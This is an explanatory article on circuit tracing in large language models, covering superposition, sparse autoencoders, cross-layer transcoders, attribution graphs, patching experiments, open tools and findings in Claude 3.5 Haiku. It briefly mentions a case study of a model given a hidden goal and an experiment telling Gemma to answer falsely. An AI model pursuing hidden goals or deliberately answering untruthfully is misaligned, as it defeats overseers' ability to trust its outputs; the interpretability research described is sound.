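# Circuit tracing and external auditing of large language models

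## What happens inside a language model, and what is a circuit?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine how a model gets from a text to a prediction, and nobody knows in advance what method the model will end up using. Circuit tracing is an attempt to find that method after training by following the steps inside the model that lead to one particular output. External auditing judges a model by how it responds to prompts and tests, without examining its internals.

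### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". The model looks this token up in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

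Each layer has two parts, the first of which is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. At the start, the vector at "is" contains nothing about France, and only attention heads can bring that information over from an earlier position. Each head performs two separate operations. One compares the current position with each earlier one to determine how much to read from each, and the other determines what the head copies from the positions it reads. Because these operations are separate, a head can cause errors that look senseless from the outside but follow directly from the weights. Elhage and colleagues found that in one-layer models, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

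The MLP layer comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of its neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero) and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back. If *x* is the residual stream at one position when it enters a layer, the whole layer comes to two lines:

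y = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x′ = y + MLP(y)

Both lines only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers added. Tracing depends on a researcher being able to split the stream back into those contributions.

After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Paris" has the highest probability. The software then chooses a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

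### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons are hard to use as the unit for explaining a model's computation because some respond to several unrelated things. This is true even though researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for brains. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked and found that it was not responding to something cats and cars have in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests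 (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

Such neurons are called polysemantic. They make a computation much harder to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a dedicated car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place in an image, so later layers can usually tell which one is present, and the network needs fewer neurons. Superposition can fit many concepts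 because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks, which they trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with each other, so one active feature looked like slight activity in others. The nonlinear function at the output could filter out small amounts of this interference. A purely linear network never stored more than two features, however rarely they were active. The team thought it very unclear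 how much of the result applies to real networks.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why a neuron can have several meanings, either. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token in A with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, and so the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing here is in superposition. Researchers have since reopened the question of whether neurons are as unreadable as all this suggests.

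### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store concepts as overlapping directions, then the activations at any moment should be a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to recover that set. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector *x* as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how active that direction is on the current input, and *b* is a constant. The SAE computes the activities as f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where training sets *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities. The penalty makes the problem solvable by pushing most activities to zero. Without it, there would be countless ways to write a short vector as a sum of thousands of directions. Each direction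 together with its activity is a feature.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Many of its features had a meaning that a person could name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a parallel effort. Bricken's team chose SAEs, which are about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, because they worried that stronger algorithms might find features the model itself cannot use.

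They took no position on whether a model really consists of features or features are just a convenient description. There is reason for caution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with their reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The features also depend on the SAE's training text. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

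### Circuits

A circuit is a set of units and connections that together perform a computation. Olah and colleagues define it more formally as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. The units can be neurons, attention heads or SAE features. The car detector is an example of a circuit. Window and wheel detectors feed into it through weights that favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Claims about a circuit can be refuted, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

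The classic example in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again. Two attention heads in different layers cooperate:

1. At the position of "Dursley", a head in the earlier layer copies in information about the token just before it, so that this position now carries a mark for "preceded by Mr".
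2. At the second "Mr", a head in the later layer compares the current token with those marks, finds the match at "Dursley", and copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its logit.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because the second step needs the output of the first. To check this account of how the heads work, the 2021 transformer study tested them on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless in such a sequence, but the heads still found the right token.

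*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s, long before anyone spoke of circuits. By 2015, researchers had found, by hand, single neurons in older language models that kept track of quotation marks and line length. In 2020, researchers studying vision models worked out whole algorithms from the weights between neurons. The transformer framework extended this work to language models in 2021, but it covered only models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, even though MLP layers hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. Its main discovery was induction heads, which researchers studied in larger models in 2022. In 2023, SAEs supplied readable units for the MLP layers but didn't show how those layers compute one unit from another. Transcoders made that possible in 2024.

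SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP layer because each one usually spans many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the link between a feature before the layer and a feature after it changes with every input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on one sentence, which might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether Polish surnames always do. While an SAE learns to reproduce its own input, a transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with few active features, so it can stand in for the layer. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one is then the first feature's activation on this input multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights.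 The researchers also found transcoder features no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each method, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Circuit tracing since 2025 mostly uses an extension called the cross-layer transcoder.

### Present, correlated, causal

The evidence for claims about what happens inside a model varies widely in strength. Some evidence shows only that information is present in the activations. Other evidence shows that some internal activity correlates with a behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which changing the activity changed the behaviour.

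The usual tool for showing that a model's activations contain some information is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from those activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions, so accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if it uses any. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples from image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the positions showing the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

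Research on induction heads shows how evidence can move from correlation towards causation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a rough gauge of how well it learns from earlier text. This ability appears abruptly early in training, in the same narrow window in which induction heads form. A common cause could explain the shared timing, so the team altered the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed, and the ability shifted with them. In their smaller models they also disabled attention heads one by one, more than 50,000 times. They called their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most of this learning in large models.

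Interventions provide the causal evidence. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", but replaces the activation of one component with the value it had on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from "Paris" to "Rome", that component affects which country's capital the model gives. Sharkey and colleagues note that patching cannot detect what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Interventions can also push a model into internal states that it never enters in normal use, where its behaviour may be unrepresentative.

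*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be present in a model without having much effect on its answers. The team told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways, by how closely each feature aligned with an existing probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But the flips did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from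 "True" to "False" and only 4 went from "False" to "True". So the features that ranked high on both lists help determine the answer, but these results don't justify calling them the model's representation of truth.

All of these methods need a model's weights and activations. The other way to learn about a model is to study how it responds to questions and tasks. Anyone who can prompt the model can do this, and for many purposes it is enough. But different computations can produce the same behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do a form of addition with Fourier transforms, where a person would carry digits.

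## How does circuit tracing work?

A team at Anthropic published circuit tracing in its present form in March 2025 and tried it on two models, a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a more readable model that imitates the model being studied. They correct it so that the two agree exactly on one prompt, and then map how its parts combine to produce the output.

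Their main worked example is an acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model can't simply recall the answer. It has to take one letter from each of three words, put them in the right order, and account for the N that is already there. (This model's vocabulary marks capitals with a separate token, so strictly speaking the output token is "dag".)

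### Training the cross-layer transcoder

The building blocks of the readable model are the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT has one set of features for each MLP layer of the original model. Every feature has a single encoder vector, with which it reads the residual stream at its own layer, and several decoder vectors, one for each MLP output that it helps to reconstruct. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, y(ℓ) for the true output of the MLP there, and a(ℓ) for the list of feature activations. Then

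a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each row of the matrix E(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector. The dot product of this vector with the residual stream is the feature's preactivation. JumpReLU keeps the preactivation if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

In the second line, ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's reconstruction of y(ℓ), and D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors that layer k's features use to write to layer ℓ. For example, the CLT reconstructs the fifth MLP output from features in layers one to five. The earlier transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues have only the last term, D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ), and researchers now call them per-layer transcoders.

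Training leaves the original model alone and adjusts only the CLT, to minimise the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over all features in all layers

The reconstruction loss pushes the CLT to match the output of every MLP layer, not only the model's final answer. This gives some hope, but no guarantee, that the CLT will compute things in roughly the same order as the original model.

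The sparsity loss serves the same purpose as the penalty in an SAE. aᵢ is the activation of one feature, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Without the factor ‖Dᵢ‖, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the features sparser. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then flattens out at 1. Increasing its input from 0 to 3 raises its output by about 0.995, and increasing it from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.005. So the penalty roughly counts the active features, whereas the older penalty on the sum of activations keeps growing as a feature becomes more active. The constant c sets how soon the curve flattens, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

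Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU), and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

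The extra decoders use much of those resources. For the same number of features, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders, where L is the number of layers in the model. For an 18-layer model, that is roughly nine times as many. The extra decoders make the graphs shorter. In many transformers the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it legible. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. If the original model really does work in seven steps, however, the CLT hides that.

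*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations, reports that CLTs, with their extra decoders, generally outperform per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Per-layer transcoders remain common in open research because they are easier to train and work with every later step of the method.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

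The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged. It can run on any text, but it only roughly approximates the original model. Each reconstruction is slightly off, so the next layer's features receive a residual stream unlike the ones in their training data, and the errors compound. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on only about half of a set of test prompts.

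Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens inside it, and make two changes to the replacement model.

First, at every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. This difference is a fixed vector, and it appears in the graph as an error node.

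Second, they freeze the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each position) and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Before an attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number that depends on the vector's overall size. This number is the normalisation denominator.

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on this prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. Even a useless CLT would produce an exact match, because the error nodes would make up the difference. The match also holds only for the prompt used to compute the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Experiments are needed to measure how far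 the two models diverge when perturbed.

### Why the interactions become linear

A transformer contains three kinds of nonlinear step: the MLP neurons, the formula that sets the attention patterns, and the normalisation. None of these nonlinearities now remains between features. The CLT features bypass the MLP neurons, since each feature reads from before the MLP and writes to after it. With its pattern frozen, an attention head multiplies the vector at each position it reads from by a constant matrix and a constant weight, then adds up the results. With the denominators frozen, normalisation just multiplies by a constant.

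This means that only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers occur between the point where one feature writes to the residual stream and the point where another reads from it. If the first feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to the second feature's preactivation also doubles, regardless of the other features' activations. Without the freezing, a change in one feature could shift an attention pattern and so alter the effects of all the others, and there would be no unique way to determine how much each one contributed.

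The linearity holds only up to each feature's preactivation, because a JumpReLU threshold is then applied. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, argues for breaking down the preactivation rather than the activation because the preactivation is an exact sum of contributions and that sum is still meaningful when the feature is off.

Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt but not why a head attended to "Digital".

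### What an edge means

The map of the local replacement model is the attribution graph. It has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position
- error nodes
- output nodes, one for each candidate next token

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops if it reaches one.

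If s is a source feature and t a target, the weight of the edge between them is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, which is how much the target's preactivation rises for each unit of source activation. No single number inside the original model stores this weight. It is the combined effect of all the linear routes from source to target:

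w(s→t) = Σ D(s,ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · E(t), summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's

Here D(s,ℓ) is the vector that the source feature writes at layer ℓ, and E(t) is the encoder vector with which the target reads. The matrix J(ℓ→t) is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that relates a change in the residual stream where the source writes to the resulting change where the target reads. J is a sum over paths. At every layer, a path can either stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and its copying matrix.

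In the acronym prompt, a feature for "Digital" is active at the token "Digital". The features that promote an output starting with D are active at the last token, so every path between them and the "Digital" feature goes through at least one attention head. Two features at the same position also have a direct path between them, and its strength is the same on every prompt.

Because the interactions are linear, the weights of all the edges that enter a feature add up to its preactivation.

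Computing J for every pair of nodes would be hopeless, and nobody does it. Instead the software works backwards from one target at a time, using backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives when a network trains. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, spell out the steps:

1. Mark the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat them as constants.
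2. Place the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream. For an output node, use that token's unembedding vector minus the average one.
3. Run a backward pass. At every earlier layer and position, this gives a vector that measures how much the target would gain from anything written there.
4. For each source, take the dot product of that vector with what the source writes, multiplied by the source's activation.

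One backward pass gives every edge into one target, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. In their work on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen trace from at most 7,500 feature nodes. They start from the most likely output tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. A graph takes seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

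The 2024 method of Dunefsky and colleagues already used stop-gradients and transcoder edges, but it searched for circuits greedily. It started from a target, extended each path by one step, kept the strongest few and repeated. Ameisen and colleagues added the cross-layer features and the error nodes, and they instead rank nodes by their effect through the whole graph.

Circuit tracing works prompt by prompt, even though the direct virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, because those weights contain interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two of them have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games. The list made more sense when they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often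 and how strongly the two features are active together, but this correction then strongly affected which connections seemed to matter. A graph for a single prompt avoids much of the problem because it includes only features that are active on that prompt.

### A toy graph

A five-node graph, modeled on a small part of the acronym graph but with invented numbers, illustrates the rest of the calculation. The embedding of "Digital" activates a feature F1 that responds to the word. F1 activates a feature F2 that promotes outputs starting with D, and both features raise the logit for "DAG". An error node also feeds into F2.

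F1 gets all its input from the embedding and has an activation of 2.0. The virtual weight from F1 to F2 is 1.5, so that edge contributes 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0. The error node adds 1.0, which makes F2's activation 4.0. The virtual weight from F2 to the logit is 0.5, so F2 contributes 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the logit. F1 also has a direct edge to the logit with a virtual weight of 0.25, which contributes 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.5.

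| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| embedding → F1 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| F1 → F2 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| error → F2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| F2 → logit | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| F1 → logit | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The last column is the absolute value of each edge divided by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. An edge that suppresses its target therefore counts as much as an equally strong edge that excites it.

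These shares measure one-step influence. F1 also acts on the logit through F2, and to count such indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² then give the strength of all two-step paths, those of A³ the three-step paths, and so on, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares. The sum of all of them is the influence matrix

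B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because no path in the graph ever returns to where it started. In the toy graph the longest path has three steps, so A⁴ and everything after it is zero.

The logit's row of B gives each node's total influence on the output:

- F2: 0.8, all of it direct
- F1: 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 through F2, so 0.8
- embedding: 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, since everything it does goes through F1
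- error: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

F1's direct edge to the logit is a quarter as strong as F2's, but the two have the same total influence because three quarters of F2's input comes from F1. The influences of the embedding and the error node add up to 1.0 because every path in the graph starts at one of them. In this graph, 20% of the influence on the output starts at the error node, which represents what the features can't explain. If a graph has several output nodes, the calculation averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

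### Pruning

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the smallest set of top nodes that accounts for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. In the toy graph, the four influences add up to 2.6, and 80% of that is 2.08. F1, F2 and the embedding add up to 2.4, and no two of them reach 2.08, so pruning keeps all three and removes the error node.

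A second round prunes the edges among the surviving nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. In the toy graph, this keeps all four remaining edges, since even the weakest, from F1 directly to the logit, has about 7% of the total.

On real prompts, the default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off between graph size and completeness on a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. The graph has 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70 at the default threshold, 236 nodes and 0.87 at a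 threshold of 95%, and 27 nodes and 0.58 at 70%. The team says its thresholds are arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths and a graph that a person can still read.

A researcher could also get a smaller graph by training a sparser CLT. Lindsey and colleagues report that combining sparser training with pruning works best. They advise training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have, then pruning the graph down to the desired size.

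### Labelling features and grouping them

Up to this point everything is automatic. The nodes are still only numbered features, and someone has to work out what they stand for.

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text snippets on which it is most active and the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers tend to be easy to label because they respond to particular words, and features in late layers because they promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers may also look at which other features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. The team at first mislabeled a feature that detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Because a 5 tended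 to come next in the text snippets, they took the feature to mean "the sum ends in 5".

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. Three different features are active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt, each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters about the word is that it starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode. They want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the members of the target supernode, with more weight on members that get more of their input from outside it.

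Researchers still do much of the grouping by hand, and it is partly a matter of judgement. The team tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the labour.

With the supernodes in place, the acronym graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". Some of these combine into "say DA_" and then "say DAG", which raises the logit for the output token. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the logit, through attention heads alone. Separate features that mark that the text is inside an acronym and that the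 acronym has begun with N also raise the logit.

"National" has almost no influence on the output in the graph. The team suspects that it works mainly by changing what the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph can't show.

### Testing the graph by constrained patching

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing features inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

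Intervening on a cross-layer feature can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the MLP at layer 3 may have produced its output partly in response to what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher injects a change at layer 2, layer 3 will already react to it, so injecting the change at layer 3 as well counts that reaction again. Over many layers, the double counting can become large.

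Constrained patching avoids this. For a feature with activation *a*, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a range of layers and a factor M by which to multiply the activation.
2. Take the MLP outputs that the original model produced on this prompt. At each layer in the range, add (M − 1) · *a* times the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and let the original model run normally from the last layer of the range onwards, with attention patterns still frozen.

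Nothing inside the range can respond to the change. The real MLP layers after the range run normally, and the test is how their outputs change.

In the toy graph, suppose M is −1, so that F1 goes from 2.0 to −2.0. Its edge to F2 becomes −3.0. Adding the error node's 1.0 gives −2.0, which is below the threshold, so F2 switches off. The logit loses the 2.0 it had from F2, and F1's contribution changes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the graph predicts that the logit will fall from 2.5 to −0.5. With attention frozen, the drop in F2 is nearly guaranteed, because it follows from the same fixed vectors that defined the edge. It is less certain that the original model's logit will fall as far as predicted once F2 is off. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments really test the knock-on effects.

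On the acronym prompt, the researchers set the features of one supernode at a time to the negative of their original values. Suppressing a word's features also suppressed the features for its first letter. Activity in the "say DA_" group fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected if the group combines the two.

They also tested where in the model the effects arise. According to the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are all in layer 13 or later. If the patched range includes those layers, their MLP outputs are held fixed, so suppressing "Analytics" can't affect the output through them. The suppression should therefore have a steady effect for ranges that end before layer 13 and a shrinking effect as the range extends further. The team tested this by varying where the range ended for each of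 the "Analytics" features.

The tests involve a fair amount of choice. For each supernode, the team used the range of layers that suppressed the output most. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the output, so the team used negative values. Even at −1, suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" barely changed the logit, and "say _A", which consists of a single feature, had a visible effect only at −5. The team attributes this to the features capturing only part of the real mechanism, which means researchers have to overcompensate. That is plausible, but such a large intervention also makes it easier to get some effect in the expected direction.

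The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features layer by layer within the range, so it captures more of a feature's effects, including indirect ones. However, each round of decoding and encoding adds errors, and the result no longer isolates the edges the researcher wanted to check.

### Open tools

Anthropic's models are closed, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Haiku, but they can run the same kind of experiment on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for this in May 2025, two months after the method came out. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

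*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that takes a model, a ready-made set of transcoders and a prompt, then computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling, and runs interventions. It has handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software of this kind. The smallest setups run on a free online GPU. Interventions use iterative patching by default, with constrained patching as an option, so two people who both report an "intervention" on a graph may not have run the same test.

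As a demonstration, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers multiplied those features by −4 and turned on California features at ten times their strength on a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

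The list of supported models has since grown. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI.

Neuronpedia, a website run by the company Decode Research, generates graphs for a few small models on request, so people can make them without writing code. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, according to Lindsey and colleagues. That month the site also added buttons for suppressing or boosting nodes and supernodes, which Lin (2025) describes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with an additional kind of node for attention, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS.

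Some groups built their own versions from scratch. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library for the graphs, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported a replication in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

Training a CLT is still the most resource-intensive step, and Anthropic hasn't released its training code. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer an open substitute in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs. Training also requires a lot of storage, because it uses the activations of every layer on hundreds of millions of tokens. For this run, the activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced that to about 4. The finished CLT goes into circuit-tracer, which computes the graphs.

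## What computations has circuit tracing found?

Most of the well-known findings come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published alongside the method in March 2025. It describes ten case studies, which cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and a model that researchers had given a hidden goal.

The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these examples come from that quarter. They call the examples existence proofs. Each one is evidence that a mechanism operates in Haiku, which is now an old model, on certain prompts, but not that it is common there or exists in other models. The team labelled the features and formed the supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results, but they didn't register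 their hypotheses in advance.

### Two-step recall

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or had memorised that Dallas and Austin go together.

The attribution graph contains both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit for "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features.

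When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, activity fell in the Texas group but hardly changed in the "say a capital" group, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, activity fell in the "say a capital" group but hardly changed in the Texas group. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

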